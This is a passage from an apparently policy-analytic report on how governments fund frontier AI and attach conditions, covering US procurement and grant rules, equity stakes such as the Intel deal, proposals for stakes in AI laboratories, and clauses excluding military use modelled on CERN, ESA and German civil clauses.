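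Industry objected to the clause, and not only for political reasons. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the firms that still objected to the revised version in August. The final clause took effect on 19 October. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, and it drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements. GSA also capped what a vendor pays for removal at 25 per cent of the order's value.

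The government kept two powers that deserve more attention than the wording it gave up. It may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend use at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem.

In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the suspension power because AI tools often behave unexpectedly. He thinks the final text leaves less room for political abuse, though an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and vendors presumably don't either. A company that cannot predict what will fail the test has a reason to avoid any answer that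 might annoy the people running it.

Joint funding could help. A government that shares a model with five others would have to persuade them to accept its idea of neutrality, and a coalition of left-wing and right-wing governments would probably agree only on a minimal standard, such as accuracy. This would protect the content of the shared model but do little for researchers whose own government pays them.

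### Who gets the grants

In August 2025 Trump signed a second order, on research grants and other discretionary awards. *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025) requires every agency to appoint a senior official, normally a political appointee, to review new calls for applications and individual awards. Awards must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where that applies, and may not promote "anti-American values". Expert reviewers can still score proposals, but the appointees may not routinely defer to the reviewers. Agencies must also include terms that let them end a grant "for convenience", including when it no longer fits their priorities.

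The administration's reasons are mixed. Trump complains that outsiders cannot reproduce many results of federally funded research, that universities spend too much of the money on overheads, and that applicants who can afford expert help have an advantage. Many scientists would agree with at least some of these complaints. He also objects to grants for teaching critical race theory and to the millions of dollars the National Science Foundation (NSF) spent on AI-powered "social media censorship tools". Some of the researchers involved would presumably describe their work as detecting misinformation.

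Elected politicians have always set priorities for research, and earlier administrations also attached social aims. Under President Biden, the Energy Department's science office required applicants to include a plan for promoting inclusion. A conservative physicist could fairly have called that a political condition, but it applied to every applicant, and they could read it before applying. The 2025 order lets an appointee judge individual projects and end them later because priorities have changed. Researchers can adapt to a known requirement, even one with little merit, but they cannot plan around what a future official might dislike.

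Trump told the budget office to allow exceptions to the termination rule for awards under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories. Companies would be unlikely to build a factory with funding that the government could end at any time. A laboratory planning a training run two years ahead has the same problem, but an ordinary research grant would not give it this protection.

In May 2026 the budget office proposed a government-wide rule to carry out the order. The Associated Press' *White House moves to give political appointees more power over federal grants* (2026) reports that the office blamed the Biden administration for poor oversight that had let money reach "woke" programmes. Scientists replied that partisans without relevant expertise would control the money and that reviews would take longer. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules*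 (2026) reports almost half a million responses to the proposal, although a later count in Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) gives at least 164,000 comments.

The rule would also restrict work with foreign partners. Song (2026), in *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, interviewed a physicist who helped discover the Higgs boson at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. The physicist explained how such a rule would have stifled that work. Any joint AI project with American researchers could face the same restrictions.

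Researchers came under pressure before the rule was in place. In 2025 the administration ended about 2,300 grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), worth nearly $4 billion, according to Persuasion's *Trump's Threat to Scientific Research*, and a federal appeals court later ruled against the administration. Those grants were for medical research, but the NSF pays for a good deal of academic AI research. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) found that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting unit, had initiated terminations there and that the White House had also flagged awards to cut. These records are stronger evidence than the order because they document officials outside the science agency choosing which grants to end.

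In September, Congress barred the budget office from finalising the rule through 11 December 2026, as Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) explains. The administration also appears to have dropped a separate plan for political control of NIH awards after both parties objected, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). However, the block leaves room for other agencies to act. More than 100 organisations told Congress in November that the NSF and the Education Department had proposed similar rules, and that NASA and the Energy Department were among several agencies trying to adopt parts of the original. Rosa DeLauro, who is due to lead the House Appropriations Committee in January, insists that any final budget deal stop the rule, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

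### From pressure to holding on to power

The American cases show pressure on what models tell federal users and on which researchers get paid, but not a government using a publicly funded frontier model to stay in office, which is still a forecast. Even China's best-known abuses, such as the police tracking of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, relied largely on cameras, databases and older recognition software.

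The forecast deserves some weight, because the powers in these documents would be useful to such a government. It would want models that do not refuse its requests, suppliers that are afraid of losing its business, and few independent researchers with the money to study how a model influences voters. Each power also has a respectable use, and officials who adopt them one at a time may have no plan to combine them. How a government might then use AI to seize power is a separate subject, which matters most for terms on who controls the models.

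There is also evidence against the forecast. Companies got the neutrality clause cut back, members of both parties resisted political control of grants, and the president's party lost Congress in November 2026. These checks have worked so far, but they came from companies, legislators and voters, not from the funding terms. Someone drafting a ten-year agreement should not assume that a future legislature will step in each time.

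### Warning signs in the documents

Almost any of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so one alone proves little. Several in the same agreement should worry a reader, especially if the funder refuses to change any of those terms.

| What to look for | Why it matters | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones that reward world rank or market share | The programme succeeds only if other countries fall behind | Ministers like to boast, and the real milestones may be technical |
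| A ban on foreign chips, models or partners | It creates captive customers and can block joint research | The foreign supplier may be insecure or may cut off supplies |
| Subsidised exports that bundle chips, hosting and models | The buyer may be unable to leave, and the seller's government can cut it off | A bundle may be cheaper, and the buyer may have a right to keep the weights |
| A neutrality rule that lists only one side's ideas as bias | Officials can penalise answers they dislike | Somebody wrote the rule after a particular scandal |
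| Secret tests, or "other factors" that the funder can choose later | The recipient cannot know or contest the standard | Developers can train a model to pass a published test |
| Appointees who can overrule expert reviewers without written reasons | Money can go to loyal researchers | Reviewers can favour famous institutions |
| Termination whenever the funder's priorities change | Every later request carries an implied threat | Governments often include this right when they buy goods |
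| Use for "social stability" or "public order" without an outside check | The funder could turn the model on its opponents | The funder may have disasters or organised crime in mind |

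## Choosing the form of the funding

A funding condition works only while the funder still has something that the recipient wants or fears losing. A university that has spent its whole grant has little reason to answer a ministry's questions about the results, but a company with state-guaranteed debts will probably keep answering until it has repaid them. The form of the support therefore determines much of what a purpose clause can achieve. It also affects the funder's own aims, because a government that buys shares in an AI company makes money when the company grows, even if it bought them for another reason.

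### Six forms of support

| Form | What the funder can demand | How long its hold lasts | Aims it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | A research plan, outside tests, publication, limits on use | Until the last instalment, or longer with a clawback | National prestige, and money for researchers whom ministers like |
| Purchase contract | Features, security, a licence to use the model | While the government is a customer worth keeping | Those of the ministry that buys, including military ones |
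| Computing time | A description of each training run, and inspection while it runs | Until the run ends and the weights leave the machine | Favouring domestic companies |
| Loan or guarantee | Financial reports, and limits on selling the company or moving it abroad | Until the borrower repays or refinances | Growth, because the state loses money if the company fails |
| Shares | Votes, board seats or vetoes, if the agreement grants them | Until the government sells | Profit and market share |
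| Government-run project | Anything an owner and employer can demand | As long as the project exists | Whatever the government of the day wants |

Providing computing time gives a funder the tightest control while the laboratory is using it. The operator of a public supercomputer can stop a job within minutes, whereas a ministry that provides money may not learn about a forbidden project until a year later. But once a laboratory has finished its training run and copied the weights to its own servers, it no longer needs the operator. The funder could forbid the copying, but a government would then physically hold a frontier model, which conflicts with the aim of limiting the concentration of power.

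A government can attach conditions to a loan through covenants, which are promises that let the lender demand immediate repayment if the borrower breaks them. Banks use covenants to stop borrowers from taking on too much debt, and a government could add one about weapons. A company that is doing well can end its covenants early by borrowing from a bank to repay the state, so covenants bind struggling companies longest.

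A government-run project needs no funding conditions, since the state employs the researchers and owns the model. Nobody outside the project can refuse an order, so any protection against the concentration of power has to come from the project's internal rules. This form is the furthest from the independent laboratories Bengio proposed.

Drafters usually want the funder to keep leverage over the recipient for as long as possible. This is sensible if they mainly distrust the recipient, but it also gives an untrustworthy funder more years in which to ask for favours. For a nonprofit such as LawZero, the best form is probably a grant in instalments, with the dates and amounts fixed at signing and each payment dependent on published tests rather than a minister's approval. The government could still stop paying for forbidden work, but it would find it harder to use the next payment to make new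 demands.

### Whether the recipient will accept the condition

A recipient will accept a condition if the support is worth more to it than the condition costs. For example, suppose a laboratory wants to borrow $20 billion for data centres (all figures are invented). Lenders charge 8 per cent interest, or 6 per cent if the government guarantees the debt, so the guarantee is worth $400 million a year. In return, the government requires outside testing of every new model, which delays releases and costs the laboratory $300 million a year. The laboratory accepts because it is still $100 million a year better off. If the government also bans sales to armed forces, raising the total cost to $600 million a year, the laboratory will decline the guarantee, borrow at 8 per cent and keep its military customers.

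The guarantee has a cost for the government. Lenders charged the extra two points mostly to cover the risk of default, and taxpayers now bear that risk.

A laboratory is less likely to accept a condition that outlasts the support. Suppose the guarantee runs for five years and the testing requirement for ten. Ignoring discounting, the guarantee is then worth $2 billion in total and the testing costs $3 billion. The laboratory should refuse, even though it would gain in each of the first five years. If it signs anyway, it will have a good reason to break the agreement in year six, when only a penalty could stop it.

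The cost of a condition also varies between companies. A laboratory that earns a third of its income from military customers would lose that income by accepting a ban on military use, while one with no such customers would lose nothing. The laboratories that accept a condition will therefore tend to be those that would have met it without the funding. This makes the condition look more successful than it is, because a government can report that every recipient complies even though the companies it was worried about never applied. The condition still has some value because it stops a well-meaning laboratory from changing its policy later.

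### Where public money is too small

For the largest companies, ordinary public funding falls far short of passing the test. Canada's budget for AI infrastructure averages about C$185 million a year, less than 1 per cent of what Abecassis and colleagues expect the machines for one leading training run to cost in 2028. China's state AI fund would pay for less than half of those machines. Plans for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme alone run to hundreds of billions of dollars over the coming years, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Is President Trump About to Buy a Stake in OpenAI?* (2026). That figure is loose, but even a tenth of it would be far more than Canada's budget.

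The companies can also raise money easily. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in its funding round of March 2026, according to Insider.gr's *Mερίδιο 5% στην OpenAI εξετάζει να δώσει ο Σαμ Άλτμαν*. At that price, it could raise $200 million, the most it could earn from its 2025 defence contract, by selling about one four-thousandth of its shares. It is therefore unlikely to accept an expensive limit on its business for that amount.

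Funding conditions can bind universities, start-ups, nonprofits and large companies in financial trouble, but probably not a leading AI company with willing investors. The Pentagon's proposed computing arsenal would be big enough to tempt such a company to accept conditions, if Congress paid for the arsenal and the Pentagon shared it.

Governments can offer things that private investors can't, such as export licences, building permits and connections to the power grid. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to license some sales of AI chips to China on condition that the government got a share of the proceeds, which Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* puts at around 15 to 20 per cent. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is one of the world's richest companies and needs no subsidy, but only the government could give it permission to sell. This is not public funding, and licence conditions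 can serve bad aims as easily as good ones. Still, the example suggests that a government serious about limiting frontier companies should consider regulation before funding.

### What American law already allows

An American administration can attach many conditions to funding without a new law. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the legal research institute LawAI, reviews the options and considers funding conditions among the more promising. It discusses them as a safety measure. A condition could require a laboratory to follow set practices while it trains a model, to pass an outside audit before release, or to report every purchase of advanced chips.

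The president's power is clearest for contracts. Under the Procurement Act, he can set purchasing policy for the whole government, and courts generally uphold an order if it has a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient buying, which is a lenient standard. An administration could add an AI clause to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchases, and the clause would then appear in every contract of the relevant type.

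Grants are different because the Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to spend. LawAI therefore expects most new grant conditions to come from legislation, though agencies have a lot of discretion in how they run their programmes. Trump's 2025 order on grants relied heavily on that discretion.

For loans and guarantees, the memo points to Title III of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president give companies subsidies, loans and loan guarantees, or buy from them, to build up industrial capacity for national defence, and the government could attach conditions to this support. The president must personally determine that the product is essential to national defence and that Title III is the most cost-effective way to get it. The defence department oversees the awards, but the government has also used them for civilian needs, including $133 million for face masks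 in April 2020. The fund is small unless Congress adds to it. The version of the Act in the memo was due to expire in September 2025, so a drafter should check which powers Congress has renewed.

A company can avoid any of these conditions by refusing the money. LawAI suggests partly addressing this weakness by forbidding recipients to do business with companies that reject the conditions. It calls this approach novel and aggressive but thinks it would probably survive in court. Hegseth's order that defence contractors cut their ties with Anthropic showed how such a rule might affect the company it targets. The government can use all of these powers to impose bad conditions as well as good ones. An administration can use the Procurement Act to exclude domestic surveillance from its contracts, and its successor can use the same act to remove that exclusion.

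### The Intel deal

Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains that for decades the US government encouraged industries with grants and tax breaks and generally avoided owning them. The Trump administration instead takes shares in companies. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025), the administration reasons like a venture investor, who thinks it inefficient to subsidise a company without getting part of the gains.

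The largest of these deals came in August 2025 with Intel, the chipmaker. Intel announced that the government would invest $8.9 billion and receive 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9 per cent of the company. Almost none of this money was newly committed, because the administration converted awards Intel had already won into a purchase of shares. These awards were $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act and $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make trusted chips for the defence department.

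Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice to investors that American securities law requires, gives the details. The government received only 274.6 million shares at the closing, so at first it directly held a little over 6 per cent of Intel. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, held by a third party until Intel receives the Secure Enclave payments. The government also got warrants, which are rights to buy about 5 per cent more at $20 a share, but it can use them only if Intel's holding in its foundry business, the part that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 per cent. This is a neat way to enforce a condition, because if Intel sells control of the factories, the other shareholders pay for it automatically and nobody has to prove a breach in court.

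In exchange, the government gave up much of its influence over how Intel uses the money. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, the amended agreement removed the project milestones, the workforce requirements and the government's share of cash flow above certain thresholds. In its press release, Intel also announced the end of the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion it had already received, "to create permanency of capital". However, Intel may still have to repay some or all of the money if it spends the awards on dividends or share buybacks, or breaches the remaining limits on expanding in certain foreign countries and on joint research with certain foreign entities.

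So the government gave up several conditions on Intel's conduct in return for a share of its profits. This has gone well financially so far. The stake was worth as much as $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion in October 2026, after a fall in chip shares, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. But a rising share price doesn't show that Intel is building what the grants were for, as meeting the milestones would have.

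The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. It has to vote as the board recommends, which adds almost a tenth of the votes to management's side and leaves other shareholders with less influence. The government may vote as it likes on some matters, including any proposal that would seriously harm its relationship with Intel. This exception would matter a great deal at an AI company. If a laboratory had signed the same agreement and its shareholders proposed to stop selling to the armed forces, the government could probably vote against the proposal.

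The deal also complicates the acceptance test, because Intel appears to have weighed what it would give up against the support plus whatever the government might do if it refused. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes board papers from an unsealed shareholder lawsuit. A Commerce Department lawyer had told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the papers record advice that "rejection will have consequences". These are the company's own papers, but the full notes of the meeting are still under seal, so the directors may have had other reasons to agree.

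A government that can threaten a company can therefore get it to accept conditions that funding alone would not. In the invented example, the laboratory would accept the $600 million condition if it expected a refusal to cost it another $300 million a year in lost permits and contracts. Anthropic refused the Pentagon despite the threat of much larger losses, but it could afford to. The test predicts only which terms a recipient will sign, and those terms may well concentrate power.

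A funding recipient may also be unable to hold the government to the agreement, as Intel warned its investors. The department can amend Intel's agreement on its own to comply with later changes in federal law, and the agreement does not bind any other part of the government. Intel wrote that enforcement against a government is also "inherently uncertain" because of the legal defences available to it. Even with a signed contract and expensive lawyers, Intel could not be sure of enforcing the terms, so a small laboratory should not expect to do better.

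### Proposals for stakes in AI laboratories

By October 2026 the Trump administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants, worth around $30 billion. A Cato Institute analyst quoted in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* says Congress had not approved the strategy. He compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams, because it regulates these companies and buys from their competitors. One deal gives the government a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain corporate decisions. In another, the government let the mining company Lithium Americas delay its loan payments in return for warrants.

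For an AI laboratory, a golden share has an advantage over Intel's terms because the government can limit its veto to a few decisions, such as selling the company or transferring the model weights, and leave the profits to investors. The government would then have no direct financial reason to want the laboratory to grow. The veto would be dangerous if it covered ordinary business or if one minister could use it in secret.

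In a quite different proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that each leading American AI company give 5 per cent of its shares to a public fund, according to a *Financial Times* report of July 2026. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth $42.6 billion. By then, White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Altman says he wants Americans to share in the gains from AI. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mention less generous motives, such as friendship with President Trump or government contracts, and investors told Axios that the proposal looked like a publicity stunt (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

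In this plan the company pays the state, so the acceptance test is reversed, and the public should ask what OpenAI would get for its $42.6 billion. It might get only goodwill, but a government with that much money in a handful of companies would have a reason to protect them from strict rules and new competitors. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes a similar point about the incentive to help the companies grow. Microsoft and Meta have reportedly shown little interest in the plan, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, and a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration.

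Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have a large say as well as a dividend. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue pay a tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so the public would own half. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

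A commission of seven would cast the votes and choose as many directors as the shares allow. With exactly half of the votes it could block a proposal but would need at least one other shareholder to pass one. The bill in the U.S. Senate contains some serious safeguards:

- The president picks commissioners from lists that congressional leaders submit, and the Senate confirms them.
- No more than four can belong to the same party.
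- The president can remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
- The commission has to publish its votes every quarter.
- It may not use its shares to coordinate companies that compete with each other.

Even so, one public body would have half of the votes in every leading American laboratory. If the commission decides by simple majority, as would be normal, four members of the president's party could control it. The bill directs commission members to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These aims are reasonable, but they do not rule out using AI for dominance abroad or against opponents at home. Sanders is responding to a real concentration of private power, but his solution would move much of that power to the state. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects on more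 commercial grounds that government directors would slow innovation. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, called the proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

The bill is a tax, so it would not need the companies' consent and the acceptance test does not apply. It would need to pass Congress, which Roll Call (2026) described as unlikely under Republican control. The Democrats take over in January 2027, but Trump could still veto it, though he said in June that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics.

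Trump's own position is not settled. He firmly rejected nationalising the leading laboratories in an interview with TIME on 1 October, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he answered "I might" when asked about stakes in the two companies. By early December 2026 he had not announced a stake in either, and attention had moved to Nvidia. White House officials want people to take his interest in an Nvidia stake seriously, but The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* calls the mechanism unclear, because Nvidia has had no grants like Intel's to convert into shares. The same problem applies to the AI laboratories, and a deal with them would probably take an act of Congress. Members of the new Congress are also likely to investigate the existing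 stakes.

### Control without ownership

A state can direct a laboratory without owning any of it. "Soft nationalisation" is the gradual growth of government control over companies that stay in private hands, through reporting duties, permissions and contracts. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects the United States to take this route, in roughly three stages:

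- Visibility, in which the government learns what the laboratories are doing through model tests, incident reports and disclosure of large computing clusters.
- Conditional permission, in which officials have a say over training runs, releases and who may use a model.
- Operational integration, in which laboratories do classified development, depend on defence contracts and reserve capacity for the government.

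A takeover would become a serious option only if these failed or after a crisis. The article lists four possible triggers: a model with dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

The stages help sort events, but they have not occurred in order. In 2026 the United States had parts of all three at once. A new executive order set up a voluntary 30-day process for the government to test models before release. The government had foreign nationals cut off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which went beyond visibility. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Nobody had settled who had the authority to decide on a release, so officials, Anthropic and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services seem to have improvised.

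China has less need to take over AI companies, because the state can already steer them through model registration, purchasing and the allocation of compute. It also has a reason not to, since a laboratory under direct state management might lose its best researchers and fall behind.

Some of this control is sensible. If a model can find security holes in critical software, a government would be careless not to test it before release. The danger is that public support can take a laboratory through all three stages without anyone deciding that it should. A laboratory might accept free computing time and let officials inspect its training runs. Two years later the ministry asks to approve each release, and then asks for priority for its own work. Every request passes the acceptance test, because by then the laboratory has built everything around the public machine and would lose far more by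 leaving than it would have lost by declining at the start.

A drafter can slow the growth of a funder's powers by listing them all in the original agreement and requiring a new, published agreement for any addition. Capping the share of a laboratory's compute that one government provides also helps. The laboratory may well object, since a cap means turning down free computing time, but without one it may not be able to refuse the government's later requests.

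## Writing a clause that rules out military use or economic dominance

Whatever form the funding takes, somebody has to write down what the laboratory may not do with it. Suppose a government pays for a model that measures flood damage in satellite images, and the drafters want to exclude military use. They could restrict four different things:

- the funder's purpose, by having the government promise that it wants the model for flood relief and not for reconnaissance
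- the work, by forbidding the laboratory to train or test the model on pictures of tanks
- the recipient's other business, by forbidding the laboratory to take defence contracts from anyone
- later use, by forbidding everyone who gets the finished model to look for tanks with it

A promise about purpose is easy to make, because outsiders can rarely prove what a government wanted. A limit on the work itself is easier to check, but an army can still use the finished model a year later. A limit on the recipient's other business prevents a laboratory from taking a grant for flood research and moving its own funds to defence work, but it places the heaviest burden on the recipient. A limit on later use comes closest to what Bengio wanted, but it has to bind people who never signed the agreement.

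Governments and universities have tried all four, and their experience is a better guide than the wording alone.

### CERN's fence

The best-known exclusion is in the physics laboratory CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). Under the treaty, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. The treaty also lists CERN's permitted activities, mostly building and running particle accelerators and helping physicists from different countries work together. Staff may not take instructions from any government. Amendments need written acceptance from every member state.

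CERN extends the exclusion to its partners through agreements with non-member countries, which limit the use of joint results to non-military purposes. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi et al., 2025) includes an account by John Ellis, a physicist who worked at CERN for decades. Ellis recalls that a friendly meeting about a new partnership turned cold after the hosts mentioned their work on military lasers. CERN dropped another possible partner after finding that it worked on ballistic missiles. It does cooperate with some institutes that also do military research, but only where a fence across the campus separates the two groups. Ellis admits that CERN can hardly monitor each of its 12,000 or so outside researchers.

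CERN's exclusion of military work has lasted more than 70 years, but it has been easy to maintain. A proton accelerator is of little direct use to an army, and because CERN publishes everything, a military partner would get no secret advantage from joining. The exclusion also hasn't kept politics out of CERN. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's members decided not to renew the agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes that expired in 2024.

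### How "peaceful" came to include defence

The *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (2005), which the first members signed in 1975, limits cooperation to "exclusively peaceful purposes". This clause limits the purpose of cooperation without mentioning the military, so it is less strict than it sounds. The treaty also lets member states use the agency's inventions free of charge "for their own purposes", and a state that helped to pay for a programme can order the programme's products for its own purposes if it covers the cost.

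Lawyers have long disagreed about whether "peaceful" means non-military or only non-aggressive, which would allow defence. IISL's *Peaceful Purposes*, a note on the same phrase in space law, describes scholars on both sides. ESA told Parsonson, in *What does “exclusively peaceful” really mean?*, that the agency and its members have always understood the term to prohibit only aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace.

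The word "always" is hard to reconcile with how ESA used to talk. Klimburg-Witjes, a researcher at the University of Vienna, says the agency played down the military side of Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, in the early 2000s and stressed its benefits for science and the environment. In *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan* (Posaner, 2025), ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, said defence had once been a "forbidden" topic. He said the treaty needed no change, and that the members' request for a programme was the best proof that they agreed.

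In November 2025 ministers meeting in Bremen approved €1.35 billion for European Resilience from Space, according to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025). This is about 6 per cent of ESA's three-year budget. The programme includes a network of observation satellites meant to send back very sharp images less than 30 minutes apart. ESA (2025) called the mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" a historic change.

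The agency has since created a directorate to serve its members' security and defence priorities, which ESA's *Laurent Jaffart appointed Director of Resilience, Navigation and Connectivity* (2026) describes as compliant with the treaty. In April 2026 it agreed with the European Defence Agency on a joint study of what armed forces will need from observation satellites up to 2040 and beyond, according to The Brussels Times' *ESA, EDA join forces to boost Europe's Earth observation capabilities*. Key4biz's *Spazio, Aschbacher (Esa): "Autonomia è urgenza per l'Europa"* reports Aschbacher as saying that defence ministries provide a growing share of national contributions. In December 2026 the treaty still contained the words "exclusively peaceful purposes".

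ESA may well be right about the law, and its members had good reasons to worry about Russia. But the episode is discouraging for anyone drafting such a clause, because the governments that had accepted the limit also interpreted it, and no parliament had to ratify a new text. "Non-aggressive" also describes the user's intentions, and a recent picture of a tank column is equally useful to the army defending a town and the army attacking it.

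Something similar happened in Flanders. From the 1990s, the regional government effectively barred public funding for military research at civilian institutions. Altmann and colleagues recount that a minister allowed such funding in 2018 as long as the research did not support offensive weapons, and that the government has since relaxed the rules again.

### Civil-only money in the EU and Germany

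Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, had a plainer rule that every project had to focus exclusively on civilian applications. The rule restricted little beyond the funded work itself, so a company could use a grant to develop a drone for inspecting bridges and later sell it to an army. Arms manufacturers could also take part, and Altmann and colleagues mention protests in Spain over universities that had joined EU-funded projects with Israel Aerospace Industries.

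In April 2025 the European Commission proposed a "targeted exception" that would let the European Innovation Council (EIC), the part of Horizon Europe that backs start-ups, support dual-use technology, Science|Business reported. Research ministers agreed in September, on condition that the exception stayed limited, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. The change became law in December as part of *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* and took effect for EIC funding on 17 June 2026. The EIC also opened a €100 million scheme to buy shares in growing defence companies, according to Science|Business's *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence*.

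That is roughly a thousandth of Horizon Europe's seven-year budget, and most of the programme remains civilian. But the exception was in use only 14 months after it was proposed. The current programme ends in 2027, so the regulation for its successor will determine how much of the civilian rule is kept. In November 2026 the European Parliament approved its mandate to negotiate that regulation with governments, according to Mediafax's *Șapte programe de finanțare din viitorul buget al UE intră în negocieri*.

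More than 70 universities and research institutions in Germany have a "civil clause", a commitment to research only for civilian and peaceful ends. The first dates from 1946, when the occupying powers banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin, which had helped to develop the V2 rocket. Universities adopted many of the later clauses themselves after long debates in their senates, and at Frankfurt the students voted on theirs. A civil clause usually covers everything the institution does, including work that is not publicly funded.

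A university's own clause is weak against the state that funds the university. In 2024, Bavaria passed a law that pushes its universities to cooperate with the armed forces and forbids civil clauses. Opponents challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court in 2025, so anyone drafting terms for a Bavarian university should check whether it is still in force. The federal government, which is paying for half of LawZero's expansion, has also promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research and lists AI among the technologies it wants for the armed forces.

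A joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy has warned that some civil clauses may violate the constitution's protection of research freedom, depending on their wording and on whether they are law or a voluntary declaration. A condition in a funding agreement is probably legally safer, because a researcher who dislikes it can look for money elsewhere.

### Limits on what customers do

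Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that carried much of the world's overseas telephone traffic, had a more practical rule. Its treaty, in force from 1973, opened ordinary telecommunications services to everyone but allowed specialised services, such as satellite navigation, only for non-military purposes. An army could therefore lease an ordinary telephone circuit but could not obtain a specialised service for military use. Applying the rule did not require anyone to listen to calls or guess at the user's intentions.

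The restriction lasted until 2001, when the member states turned Intelsat into a private company, which later sold services directly to the American armed forces. A clause that binds only the original recipient can stop applying when somebody buys or reorganises that recipient.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has tried to limit later use more directly. Its statute requires it to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance is not used "in such a way as to further any military purpose". The agency has inspectors and can count nuclear material, but a copy of a model is harder to track because it fits on a few hard drives.

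### The same weights for both uses

All of these clauses are hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because a laboratory can do only civilian work and still produce something with great military value. CERN's staff can distinguish a particle detector from a weapon. But a laboratory that improves a model's ability to read images, plan journeys or write software has improved it for both hospitals and armies, because both can use the same weights. An army may only need to ask the model a different question and give it access to different data.

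Adapting the model also costs a tiny fraction of what it cost to build. A defence contractor that has the weights can, for example, train them a little further on drone footage. A limit on the publicly funded work would not cover this training, because the contractor does it later with its own money.

CERN's other safeguard, publication, also works badly for AI. Openness makes a laboratory unattractive to military partners and lets outsiders see what it is doing, but anyone can use the results it publishes. This hardly matters for particle physics, but CERN also releases software. It gave away the software for the World Wide Web in 1993, and armies now use the web. CERN's AI strategy for 2026 to 2030 favours open-source software, so armies will be able to use some of that too. Bengio wants his laboratories to keep their advances secret, which would give them more control over later use but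 remove the openness that makes CERN's promise believable.

Civilian and military development diverge at some points, and Jürgen Scheffran, a contributor to Altmann and colleagues, suggests identifying these points and describing them with concrete parameters, as export controls do. For an AI model, these might be training data with labelled military vehicles, a test of how well it picks targets, a connection to a weapon's controls, or a version for a classified network. A clause that names such things is narrower than "no military use", but an inspector could check compliance with it.

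### Whether the money should be civilian only

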